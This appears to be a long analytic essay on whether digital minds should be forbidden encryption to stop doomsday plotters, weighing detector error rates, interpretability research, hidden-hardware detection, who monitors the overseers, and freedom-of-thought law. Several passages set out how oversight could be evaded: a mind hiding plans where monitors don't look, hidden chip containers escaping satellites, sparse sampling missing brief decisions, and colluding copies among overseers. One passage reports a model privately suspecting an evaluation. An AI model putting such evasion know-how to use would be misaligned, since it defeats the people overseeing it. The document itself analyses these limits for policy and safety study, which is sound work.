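Suppose a society runs a billion digital minds, all of them readable, and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are plotting to destroy civilization. A detector reads every mind once, flags 99.9 percent of the plotters, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. These invented error rates are generous to the detector.

The detector flags 999 plotters and misses one. It also flags about a million innocent minds, so only about one alarm in a thousand points to a plotter. If only one mind in a billion has the motive, the society has a single plotter, and the detector will almost certainly flag it, along with the same million innocents.

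One missed plotter could destroy civilization in "moderately easy bio-doom", but only a city in "easy nukes". The detector would miss one of the 1,000 plotters on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is 63 percent. It can't guarantee survival, but it is still valuable because it cuts the number of plotters at large by a factor of a thousand.

Because the detector raises false alarms, any policy toward the minds it flags would also affect innocent ones. Bostrom expects that in the world of "easy nukes", the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter once a few great cities had been destroyed. Jailing everyone this detector flagged would mean jailing a thousand innocents for each plotter. He also mentions a milder policy of barring people under only weak suspicion from the equipment and materials that an attack requires. That would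 harm a million innocent minds less, but it would do nothing about a plotter whose weapon is software.

How a second check changes the figures depends heavily on the rule for combining the results. The table assumes that all checks have the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Plotters missed (expected) | Innocent minds flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | 1 million |
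| Two checks, and both must flag the mind | 2 | 1,000 |
| Two checks, and either may flag it | 0.001 | 2 million |
| Three checks, and at least two must flag it | 0.003 | 3,000 |

If two checks must agree, about half of the alarms are genuine, but the detectors miss twice as many plotters. A majority vote among three checks keeps both false alarms and misses low, and the chance that any plotter gets through falls to about 0.3 percent.

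It is hard to make the checks' errors independent. Many of the innocent people one check flags will be vaccine researchers or novelists writing about a plague, and another check is likely to flag them again. If one check can't interpret a plotter's thinking, the others may fail too. Suppose one plotter in 10,000 has a mind that no check can interpret. Then among 1,000 plotters, the expected number missed never falls below 0.1, however many checks the overseers add.

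The overseers also can't stop after one reading, because a harmless mind may start plotting the next day. If they read everyone daily and each day's errors were independent, they would probably catch a missed plotter within a day or two. But with a single check each day, they would face a million false alarms daily, and almost a third of innocent minds would set off at least one within a year.

The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that policing meant to contain plotters could create more of them, because totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth some years after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about the size of such an effect. But if surveillance doubled the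 number of plotters, the single detector would miss two instead of one.

### Readable minds and understood minds

These error rates all hold only if overseers can recognize a plot when they see one. Overseers with full access to an unencrypted mind can copy every number in its state, but they still have to work out what the numbers mean. In a language model, researchers mostly study the activations, the internal values the network computes as it processes each token.

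*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into English. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs describing it, and the other reproduces the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reproduction is close to the original. After training, the reproductions account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

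This tests accuracy only indirectly. Anthropic, the company that developed the method, explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes.

The method's results are good evidence that overseers can already read some thoughts that a model leaves unsaid. In one safety test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to retire it and that he is having an affair, which gives it the chance to blackmail him. In one run the model declined, and its written reasoning mentioned no suspicion of a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the thought that the scenario felt constructed to manipulate it. In ten of 16 evaluations, the method found signs of such suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced it. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations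 to be more realistic, the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every case.

The descriptions usually get the theme of a text right but often invent details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such errors would matter a great deal to an overseer, because a vaccine researcher and a plotter may both be thinking about how a virus spreads, and only the details distinguish them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in claims that recur over several neighboring tokens, which are more likely to be true.

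The method also falsely flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. A detector of plots might similarly flag people who work on preventing them. At the same 4 percent rate, it would flag 40 million out of a billion innocent minds.

The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, and in the blackmail test this was too few to pick up suspicions that the model had stated openly in a small part of a long response. Describing every step would take hundreds of times as much computation as the thinking itself, because the network that writes the descriptions is as large as the one it describes and may write a few hundred tokens about a single activation. Christiano guessed that homomorphic encryption would have a similar overhead. Small classifiers that look for one concept need far less computation, but somebody has to decide beforehand which concepts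 to look for.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns against treating a clean result as proof of safety. Current methods explain only a fraction of what a model does. If a team examines 30 percent of a network's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, one may still be in the other 70 percent. An explanation can also sound sensible without describing how the network actually works. The survey gives the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of elementary algebra. These networks did one well-defined mathematical task, far fewer than a mind does, but were still hard to explain. One team published an account of the algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete.

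Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) offers some hope that overseers might not have to read a whole mind. It compares part of a model's activity with the thoughts people can consciously access, such as a plan about where to go shopping. The research found a small, changing set of unspoken words that name the concepts a model is currently reasoning with. If deliberate plotting has to pass through something like this workspace, overseers could concentrate on a small part of a mind's state. They would still leave most of it unread, and nobody has shown that a dangerous design could not take shape in the unread part.

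A mind that knew how its overseers read it might also learn to keep its plans in places they did not check. All of these results come from language models, which researchers can rerun and alter as often as they like, but nobody has an emulated brain to practice on.

### Computers that nobody has found

A ban can be enforced only on computers that the authorities know about. In work on possible treaties to limit AI, this is the problem of hidden hardware. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how well governments could control new chips, supervise known ones and find hidden ones. They expect that as the machine needed for a violation gets smaller, the search for hidden chips will fail first.

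A facility's size here means the number of H100 chips that would match its computing power. At 10,000 chips, a facility draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually identify it. One automatic classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all of those below. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like the equipment on hospital and supermarket roofs. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-meter container and use about as much electricity as a mid-size business, of which there are millions.

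Ownership records help, but they don't cover every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner is actively hiding them.

Researchers are looking for other ways to find such sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which officials would interview the researchers, hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians a data center needs, and would encourage whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including some for uncovering secret projects,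 and lists loss of privacy among their drawbacks. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could hide computers under the sea, and how well heat, sound or cameras would reveal them. Interviews and whistleblowers work best for large projects, but a container of chips may need only a handful of people, and none of them has to be a scientist if a digital mind does the design work.

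Most of this research is about training new AI systems, which takes far more computation than running a finished one, but a hidden designer would only need to run one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so 13 could hold the model, and a container with 100 could hold seven such models. Nobody knows whether a system of that size could design a black-ball technology, but satellites could not find the system.

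The owner of a hidden machine has no reason to encrypt anything on it, because nobody else will read it. Encryption would also make the same designer much easier to find. If encrypted thought takes a thousand times as much computation, keeping up the original speed would require about 13,000 chips and 13 megawatts, which is within the range that satellites can detect. A ban on encrypted minds would therefore not affect hidden machines, and might lead some plotters to use them. It would burden minds in known data centers, many of which would want encryption for Christiano's reason, to protect themselves from whoever runs the hardware. But a container of advanced chips costs millions of dollars, so some plotters could not get a machine of their own, and the ban would still stop them.

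The computation needed is likely to fall as algorithms improve. If it halves every year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take 100 in less than seven years. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a 2023 interview with a researcher who studies the control of AI hardware, suggested that dangerous training might be possible on home computers within a decade or two. Its host, Rob Wiblin, expected that tracking every dangerous concentration of computing power would by then be impractical and invasive.

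Governments could do more about chips that haven't been made yet. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onward, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. Their analysis leaves out ordinary processors and the graphics cards in gaming computers, which a ban on all unmonitorable computation would have to include.

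### What a monitor has to know

Overseers can catch a black-ball design only if they can recognize it. They could give their monitors a list of known designs, but every monitoring station would then hold a weapons catalog that somebody could steal. The list would also miss new designs, which are the main reason to fear hidden designers.

To recognize a new design, a monitor has to judge whether it would work. This takes less skill than inventing it, just as many physicists who had never thought of a chain reaction could follow Szilard's explanation of one. But each time a monitor succeeds, one more mind knows how to build the weapon. Bostrom calls a danger that comes from spreading true information an information hazard, and he notes that research into risks can increase them in this way.

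Human review exposes the recipe to more people. In a footnote to the High-tech Panopticon, Bostrom suggests that when AI flags a video feed, the system could remove identifying details and send the feed to 100 random citizens. If at least ten found it suspicious, it would go to the authorities. Such a jury could weed out most false alarms. If each citizen had a 5 percent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent mind and judged independently, a million false alarms would shrink to about 28,000.

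But citizens would still see the design if the plotter's name were removed. If each of the 999 plotters the detector caught had a working weapon in mind, about 100,000 citizens would see a design for one. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one of those citizens did.

A safer approach is to look for intentions. A monitor doesn't need to know biology to recognize that a mind wants to kill everyone, and the results from language models suggest that broad themes are easier to read than details. But the novelists and vaccine researchers would still set off false alarms, and the monitor would miss a well-meaning designer who was about to publish something terrible by mistake.

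### Why Bostrom finds the alternatives insufficient

If reading minds has all these problems, other ways of stopping an attack look more attractive. Bostrom considers four that do not involve watching everyone and concludes that none is a general solution.

Secrecy fails because somebody else can make the same discovery independently. Secrecy laws also have gaps. In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defense agencies order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but it does not cover inventors who never apply for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes further and treats all information about designing nuclear weapons as classified from the start, no matter who thought of it. Scientists have mostly been halfhearted about censoring themselves. When they argued about whether to publish certain research on avian flu, the controversy drew more attention to the results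 than quiet publication would have.

Controls on materials work well against some threats, but not when too many industries need the ingredients or everyone already has them, as with the glass and batteries in "easy nukes". Deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught. Greater caution by responsible scientists does not stop someone who wants the disaster to happen.

These are good reasons to think that no single measure would be enough in every case. But Bostrom wants a capacity that would work against almost any black ball, and reading minds fails that standard too, since the detector misses a plotter and the container stays hidden. Premise 4 also requires more than he shows. Each measure fails against some weapon, but an attacker needs a single weapon that gets past all of them. A plague whose recipe had leaked, made by someone who could not be deterred, might still depend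 on an ingredient that only three companies sell. Reading minds is necessary only against a weapon that defeats secrecy, material controls, deterrence and surveillance of physical spaces all at once.

### Narrower rules

Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, such as tracking key biological equipment. He warns that these measures would cover only some scenarios and might not last. Several such measures could provide some of the protection a ban would.

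Ćirković wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and to mark the dangerous branches in advance. A good map would test premise 1, and if it showed that only a few fields could produce a doomsday technology, there would be less reason to restrict work in the others. He expects critics to say that the task is too complex, because a technology nobody has predicted must have only loose connections to what people already know. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright thought no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Those examples don't show that the skeptics are wrong here. Ćirković also compares the mapmaker to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part, but mechanics learn from cars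 that have broken down, and researchers have no comparable set of ruined civilizations to study. A detailed map would also be an information hazard. And it could not justify a rule that banned only private virology, because an overseer can't tell which field an encrypted computation belongs to.

Overseers could instead let minds think in private and review only the orders they send to laboratories and robots, as *Why Civilization Goes Virtual* proposes. This weakens premise 4 if the law requires minds to send those orders in readable form. Limiting the length of their messages would help little, because dangerous information can be short. A coronavirus genome, for example, has about 30,000 letters and fits in about 7,500 bytes, the equivalent of roughly three pages of text. The review would also miss software weapons and anything a person could make from common supplies.

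Vetting minds before granting them privacy weakens premise 2. False alarms do less harm here. If examiners wrongly rejected 0.1 percent of a billion applicants, a million innocent minds would have to live without encryption, but they would not go to prison. Examiners could also take months over a single mind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI auditors were better at uncovering a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model when they had the paper's tool than when they did not. Barez and colleagues cite other work in which a comparable tool gave such auditors no clear advantage, so skilled questioning may achieve nearly as much. Vetting would still miss some plotters, and some minds would become dangerous after passing.

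A cap on the size or speed of private computation weakens premise 3, since a mind with too little computing power could not finish a design. Enforcing the cap would not require reading anyone's computations. As Heim explains in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, cloud companies know how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours, but have little idea what the customer is doing with them. It would be hard to decide where to set the cap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty would begin monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s, but the trillion-weight model would fit on 13. Better algorithms would also make any fixed cap less effective. If a cap stretched a one-year design project to 1,000 years, and algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, then after ten years the same machine could complete the project in about a year. Legislators would have to keep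 lowering the cap and prevent people from splitting the work among many small machines.

AI monitors whose memory is wiped would not affect the first four premises, but they weaken the case for a ban under premise 5 by offering similar protection with fewer drawbacks. An approved AI would read a mind, report only whether it had found a plot, and then lose everything it had read, so people would learn nothing else about that mind. This is an extreme form of what Bostrom calls structured transparency, in which decision-makers receive only the information they legitimately need. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building such a system, but leaves open how likely anyone is to succeed. Wiping the memory would also reduce the information hazard, because no monitor would keep the designs it found.

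The problem arises after an alarm. With a thousand false alarms for every genuine one, somebody has to look at the evidence before acting, and an accused mind needs to see it to reply. If the monitor has kept the evidence, a reviewer may learn the design, and if it has not, the authorities must act on a verdict that nobody can check. The mind would also need proof that the program reading it was the approved one and really deleted what it read, since anyone who controlled the monitor could use it for other purposes. A secure chip could provide this proof, but attackers have already defeated such chips.

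These measures work at different stages, so a plotter would have to get past all of them. Suppose vetting, a cap on computing power and the review of laboratory orders each stopped nine plotters in ten, and they failed independently. Together they would stop 999 of the 1,000 plotters, as many as the detector did. Nobody would have to read a mind once it had been granted privacy. A software weapon requires no laboratory, so only vetting and the cap would apply, and ten plotters would get through.

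## Whether the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much when its reasoning also leads to a conclusion that almost everyone rejects. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because the greatest conceivable being would not be the greatest if it existed only in the mind. A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. His reply showed that Anselm's argument contained a mistake without having to identify it.

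The argument for a ban may prove too much, because someone could design a weapon unobserved in their own head as well as in an encrypted mind. If the same premises also justify reading everyone's brain, then either the argument is flawed or people ought to let the authorities read their brains. Some philosophers would accept something close to the second conclusion, so pointing out this implication is not enough to refute the argument.

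### Other places to hide a design

A notebook in a locked drawer can hold a complete design, and two chemists can work one out on a walk without leaving a record. A private laboratory is more dangerous than most encrypted minds would be, because the people in it can build what they design. Parents also produce minds that nobody can read and whose eventual motives nobody can predict. About 130 million children are born each year, so if one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about 130 of those children will eventually join it.

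These examples trouble some defenders of the ban more than others. In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" that films notebooks and laboratory benches and records conversations, so anyone who accepts the Panopticon already accepts monitoring all three. Someone who wants to read digital minds but leave notebooks private has to explain why a design is more dangerous when it is encrypted than when it is written on paper.

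The Panopticon would not monitor thoughts. Szilard thought of the chain reaction while out walking, and a freedom tag would have recorded only the walk. Bostrom can accept that gap because someone who has thought of a weapon still has to build it, and the tag would film the work. The same reasoning applies to an encrypted mind, as long as the law requires it to send readable orders to laboratories and robots.

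If thinking is computation by neurons, as many neuroscientists hold, then a brain runs computation that nobody can fully read. The most successful attempts to read one use electrodes inside the skull. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports decoding silent speech in real time in three people with severe difficulty speaking. The user unlocks the decoder with a keyword, a safeguard meant to keep private thoughts from leaking out.

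Reading from outside the skull is much harder. Silent speech produces scalp signals so faint that they approach the limits of what electrodes there can resolve, according to *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (2026). In *MindAlign* (2026), Liu and Kobayashi generate sentences from brain scans, but they have to fit part of their system to each person separately.

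A plotter's thoughts would be harder to decode than these volunteers' thoughts. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026) calls speech decoders a step change in the ability to reveal someone's inner life. As the commentary *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* explains, the paper distinguishes signals in the motor cortex, which accompany a deliberate attempt to speak, from signals in the brain's network for meaning, which are active whether or not a person wants to communicate. A plotter would not try to speak, so an overseer would have to decode meaning, which Sankaran and Chiong consider the greater surveillance risk.

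### Accepting that brains should be read too

A defender of the argument can accept the comparison with brains and say that the authorities should monitor brains too if they became readable and the danger were real. On this view, monitoring would start with digital minds only because programmers can already make software readable.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have defended something more intrusive, an imagined "God Machine" that watches everyone's thoughts and changes people's minds whenever they are about to do something gravely immoral. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, they grant that the machine goes further than law, since people can break laws, but they think the "horrific badness" of the acts it prevents justifies the interference. In a passage that appears in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, they add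 that people are not free to commit serious crimes even now, and that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss.

John Harris, another philosopher, replies in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing, for a reason, not to do wrong, rather than just happening to do no wrong. This objection does not apply to a monitor that only reads, because a mind it observes can still choose badly. Harris also asks how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the machine, a question that applies to any overseer.

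The God Machine gives the ban less support than it seems to. The machine would interfere with very few people, since few set out to do anything so terrible, and no human would see anyone's thoughts. The detector in the earlier example, by contrast, put a million innocent minds under suspicion to find a thousand plotters. So someone could consistently welcome the God Machine but refuse to let officials read minds.

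A defender who accepts the comparison is consistent, but premise 5 then has to justify a greater loss. The original argument burdened digital minds, none of which yet live in encrypted homes, while the extended one would take mental privacy from 8 billion people. A defender who would want strong evidence of a black ball before doing that should want equally strong evidence before doing it to emulated people.

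Under the ban, nobody could start an encrypted mind, however harmless it seemed, because nobody could check on it later. Human brains can't be read yet either, so the same rule would forbid people to have children until somebody learned to read brains. A defender of the ban will answer that a world without children would end civilization more surely than any black ball. That is true, but a defender who says so accepts that a society should tolerate unreadable minds when forbidding them would do too much harm. An emulated person who can be safe from abuse only in an encrypted home could object to the ban on the same grounds.

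### Speed, copies, ability and solitude

A defender of the ban who does not want to monitor human brains too needs a relevant difference between brains and digital minds. Digital minds may think faster than people, copy themselves, surpass any human in ability, and work for centuries without a colleague who might betray them.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status whatever they are made of. But they don't think equal status always requires equal treatment, and they suggest that the ease of copying digital minds may call for different rules on reproduction. They also think freedom of thought needs adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the free speech of billionaires. That comparison suggests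 a rule that depends on power, since campaign finance laws barely affect people with little money.

Suppose an emulation of an ordinary accountant runs in an encrypted home at a tenth of human speed. It has no unusual abilities, and Christiano's tamper-resistant counter keeps the host from running extra copies. The ban would forbid this emulation but allow the original accountant, who thinks ten times as fast and can act physically. The emulation could live much longer, but it would take a thousand years to do a century's thinking, which would give defenders a thousand years to prepare.

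A ban on unreadable software would also miss some dangerous people. A woman whose parents edited her genes might be able to design in a week what takes a good laboratory a year. If she had the motive, she would be far more dangerous than the emulated accountant. Governments have dealt with exceptional designers before without reading their minds. While Ted Taylor was designing nuclear weapons, the American government vetted him and guarded the plutonium.

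A secret team can also do more than most single minds. A thousand scientists working for ten years put in 10,000 years of thought, and a mind running at 100 times human speed would need a century to match them. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its full scale only after one of its institute directors defected in 1989.

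Defectors are a safeguard, though. If each of the thousand scientists has one chance in 10,000 of exposing the project in a given year, the project has only a 37 percent chance of staying secret for ten years. A mind working alone has no colleagues to expose it, but that matters only if it can do a team's work by itself, which most people and most emulations of them could not.

The last test case is an artificial mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as any human and runs without encryption. Overseers using current methods would understand only part of what it was doing. The ban would allow it, even though it could do as much thinking in a year as the whole secret team and would have no colleagues who might expose it.

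Speed, copying, ability and solitude all affect how much design work a mind can do unnoticed. These factors justify a limit on that amount, which might restrict a readable mind but not an encrypted one. A defender of the ban may reply that overseers can at least try to read a powerful mind if it is unencrypted. That is a good reason to require readability above some level of capability, but not to require it of the emulated accountant.

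Overseers cannot tell from ciphertext whether an encrypted mind is an accountant or a genius, but they could still enforce a rule that treats the two differently by capping computing power or vetting minds before encryption.

Private computers may differ from human brains in a way that has little to do with designing weapons. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an AI might create conscious beings inside its own mind and abuse them, so laws to protect such beings may have to cover private thought. As far as anyone knows, a human brain cannot do this, but the private computers in one of Christiano's homes might. This is a serious reason to inspect such homes, but it is a separate argument that would hold even if no black ball existed. It is also a weaker reason to inspect a home with only enough computing power for its occupant.

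### Who reads the overseers

If anyone whose mind nobody reads might be secretly designing a doomsday technology, then so might an overseer whose mind nobody reads. In Bostrom's Panopticon, AI and human overseers watch the freedom officers, but somebody has to watch those overseers too.

The chain of overseers can be short. If each overseer can monitor a thousand minds, a billion minds need a million overseers, who need a thousand overseers of their own, who need one. Together, the overseers would add only about 0.1 percent to the population, but nobody would monitor the one at the top.

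On the figures in Sotos's model, a society can tolerate a few hidden designers. Even if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, 100 of them would pose a 1 percent risk per century. The regress is therefore an objection to an absolute rule that every mind must be read, since someone has to be the exception, but not to a rule that aims to keep the number of hidden designers low. The exception would also be unusually dangerous, with access to every weapon design the system had found and power over everyone below.

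Human overseers would all be exceptions to the ban, because nobody can read their brains. If a society adopted the ban today, it would put these overseers in charge of minds that can be read.

Mutual monitoring could close the chain into a loop of digital overseers who read one another. Whether this is feasible depends on k, the amount of computation it takes to read one unit of thought. Reading is also a kind of thinking, so it must be read too, and the total computation for each unit of original thought is 1 + k + k² + k³ + .... If k is less than 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k), so a k of 0.1 would add only 11 percent to the computation required. If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Translating every step of a language model's activity into English takes hundreds of times as much computation as the activity itself, so that method would make full mutual reading infeasible.

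Overseers could lower k by reading only samples. If a full reading had a k of 300, checking one token in 3,000 would reduce it to 0.1. They would then have a 96 percent chance of sampling at least part of a plot of 10,000 tokens, but only a 3 percent chance with a plot of 100 tokens. Spot checks could catch an overseer who was designing a weapon, but they would probably miss a brief decision to let somebody else's design pass.

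Overseers could also conspire, especially if they were copies of one system. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a related problem, in which distrustful rivals want to share an AI that enforces a treaty between them. They could build it together in a way that both understand, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. The less skilled side could instead design the AI and the more skilled side inspect it, but the less skilled side may be unable to build one that is good enough. Choosing overseers from rival groups would make a conspiracy less likely, though the weaker group would have the same difficulty checking the stronger.

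Bostrom and Shulman also suggest publishing an inspector's source code so that everyone can verify how it works. This would help, but the public could not safely read the inspector's deliberations, which would include any weapon designs it found.

### When any possibility is enough

The argument proves far too much if its defender dismisses all these comparisons on the grounds that even a tiny chance of losing civilization is unacceptable. If a disaster has probability p and would kill I people, the expected number of deaths is pI. However small p is, someone can justify a measure that causes c deaths by describing a disaster that would kill more than c/p people.

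Suppose the future could hold 10^18 people. A one in 10 billion chance of losing them all amounts to 100 million expected deaths, which would seem to justify banning chemistry lessons as well as encrypted minds. The same reasoning would also justify forbidding the ban, since there may be a one in 10 billion chance that it would stop a private mind from inventing the only antidote to a fatal plague.

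This problem is called Pascal's mugging, a term the physicist Adrian Kent credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, an unarmed mugger claims such enormous stakes that handing over the money seems worthwhile, however unlikely the claim is.

Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, does not conclude that people should ignore small risks. In 2000, he criticized safety assessments for particle colliders. Some people feared that colliders might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. An upper limit of 2 × 10^-5 on the probability of such a catastrophe still allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive. Kent puts the figure very roughly at 10^13 if future generations count too.

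Anyone who wants to forbid something because of a small risk needs a lower bound on the probability of harm, because an upper bound can show that nobody has proved an experiment safe, but not that it is dangerous. Kent says that before we let such numbers sway us, we need at least a lower bound on p, an upper bound on I, and a scan of other hypotheses for which pI is as high or higher.

If I has an upper bound, people can't make up for weak evidence by imagining a bigger disaster. In the argument for a ban, I could be 1.2 billion deaths (15 percent of humanity), the death of everyone alive, or the loss of all future generations. A defender of the ban has to choose one and use a probability that fits it, because a technology that could kill 15 percent of humanity is more likely to exist than one that could kill everyone.

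Setting a lower bound on p requires evidence that a suitable technology exists, that a mind could finish the design without new measurements, and that nothing except reading the mind would stop the attack. Researchers could use harmless substitutes to test whether a mind can finish a design without new measurements. For example, they could give an isolated AI system public data, ask it to design a virus that infects one species of harmless bacterium, and see whether the first design works. Collecting evidence that a black ball exists would be much more dangerous, because the most convincing evidence would be the design itself.

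Kent estimates the probability of his own concern, that new physics might make computers much more powerful. He gives a credence of 10 percent to one relevant possibility, measurements that go beyond quantum theory, but only 4 percent to their making computers much more powerful in theory and 1 percent to their doing so in the medium term. He thinks even credences a thousand times smaller could justify a research program, unless the problem of Pascal's mugging requires us to discount the stakes heavily. But funders can stop a research program at any time. A ban on private thought would do far more harm and be harder to reverse, so it needs better evidence.

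To scan other hypotheses, a defender would have to compare encrypted minds with secret laboratories, gifted humans and powerful unencrypted systems that nobody understands. The defender would also have to consider any disasters that a ban might cause. If a secret laboratory has a higher pI than an encrypted mind that does accounting, inspectors should visit the laboratory first.

None of this counts against a defender who has good evidence that the probability is substantial. If the invented 5 percent figure in the earlier example were well supported, ordinary caution would justify expensive precautions. But no one has produced such an estimate, and the mere possibility of a black ball is not a substitute for one.

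### Freedom of thought as an absolute limit

Some people will object to weighing these probabilities at all, because they think nobody may force their way into another person's mind, whatever the danger. International human rights law comes close to this position. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by a United Nations special rapporteur, explains that states may limit freedom of expression to protect public safety but may never interfere with freedom of thought, even in a public emergency. The UN's Human Rights Committee holds that no one may compel a person to reveal their thoughts. Shaheed also reports a widespread view that states must never punish people for intentions they have not carried out.

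Taken literally, these rules would protect a person who had worked out every detail of a plague but had not acted on it. But the right to freedom of thought is much less settled than it sounds. More than 100 national constitutions recognize it, yet Shaheed finds that courts have given it little attention, and international law does not define "thought". According to *Mind, machine, and the law*, people historically presumed that thoughts were private because the mind was inaccessible.

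In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which UN News (2025) describes as non-binding. Under it, people should be able to choose at any time whether to use or undergo such technology, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

Some of the people Shaheed consulted would count diaries, notebooks and search histories as thought, because people use them to think. He warns that protecting them absolutely would cause complications, including for the justice system, and notes that privacy law already gives them qualified protection.

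The boundary would be even harder to draw in an encrypted home, where one program might hold a weapon design in the occupant's memory, in a file or in a running simulation. If the whole program counts as thought, an absolute right to private thought would also protect a virtual weapons laboratory. If only the occupant's mind counts, programmers might design a home that encrypted the mind with one key and the files with another, which a court could obtain. The occupant could still memorize a design, but would lose some of the privacy needed to develop it.

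Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, caution against assuming that the absolute right to freedom of thought covers all mental privacy. The ordinary right to privacy has exceptions, and courts can require witnesses to disclose what they know about a crime. The paper discusses Simon McCarthy-Jones's suggestion that a judge might one day grant a warrant for a mental search. Bublitz has proposed a much narrower exception, for interventions that mainly restore a person's own freedom of thought, as some psychiatric treatment does. His proposal would rule out mental searches to prevent crime.

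Ligthart and colleagues also point out that absolute rights are hard to justify in moral philosophy. Philosophers may defend a right by its costs and benefits, by asking whether people would choose it in a hypothetical social contract, or by its fit with common moral intuitions. All three approaches tend to favor rights that allow exceptions in extreme cases, such as when one is needed to avoid a catastrophe. Some philosophers read Kant as supporting absolute rights, but his theory is controversial, partly because most people think it is right to lie to save someone from being killed.

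A right that gives way only in extreme cases would still block much of the argument for a ban. McCarthy-Jones's warrant would apply to one person, presumably on some ground for suspicion, while the ban would make every digital mind readable without any such ground. If the possibility of a black ball counted as an extreme case, the emergency would never end and the right would protect nobody. If attackers had already destroyed several cities, as in a world like "easy nukes", the right would be a much weaker objection to general monitoring.

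### Whether digital people would have the right

Human rights law was written for human beings. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" and argues that current AI systems have interests that matter for their own sake only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way.

Emulated humans would have the best claim to freedom of thought. If an emulation has the same experiences and abilities as the person it came from, it has the same moral status by Bostrom and Shulman's principle. Anyone who wants to read the emulation's thoughts but not the person's therefore needs a practical reason, and there is none in the case of the slow accountant.

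Artificial minds might also have a claim to privacy. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI called Emma, whose developers constantly monitor her thoughts during training, usually without her knowledge, to learn how she behaves when she thinks nobody is watching. The paper concludes that this probably wrongs her, much as a totalitarian state would wrong its citizens by monitoring their thoughts. Even if the developers had shaped her to consent, her consent would be suspect because it would depend on earlier deception and brainwashing.

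But a claim to privacy can have limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that many human rights make little sense for digital beings, and that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over by giving them more legitimate power. Bostrom and Shulman think that misaligned or criminal AIs may need close surveillance during part of the transition to advanced AI. They add that society may owe misaligned AIs compensation for restrictions it imposes for public safety.

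Freedom of thought could not protect every computation that no one can monitor, because an unconscious program has no thoughts of its own. Anyone who wanted this protection for a digital mind would have to let examiners confirm that the mind was a person before encrypting it.

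## What the surveillance would itself put at risk

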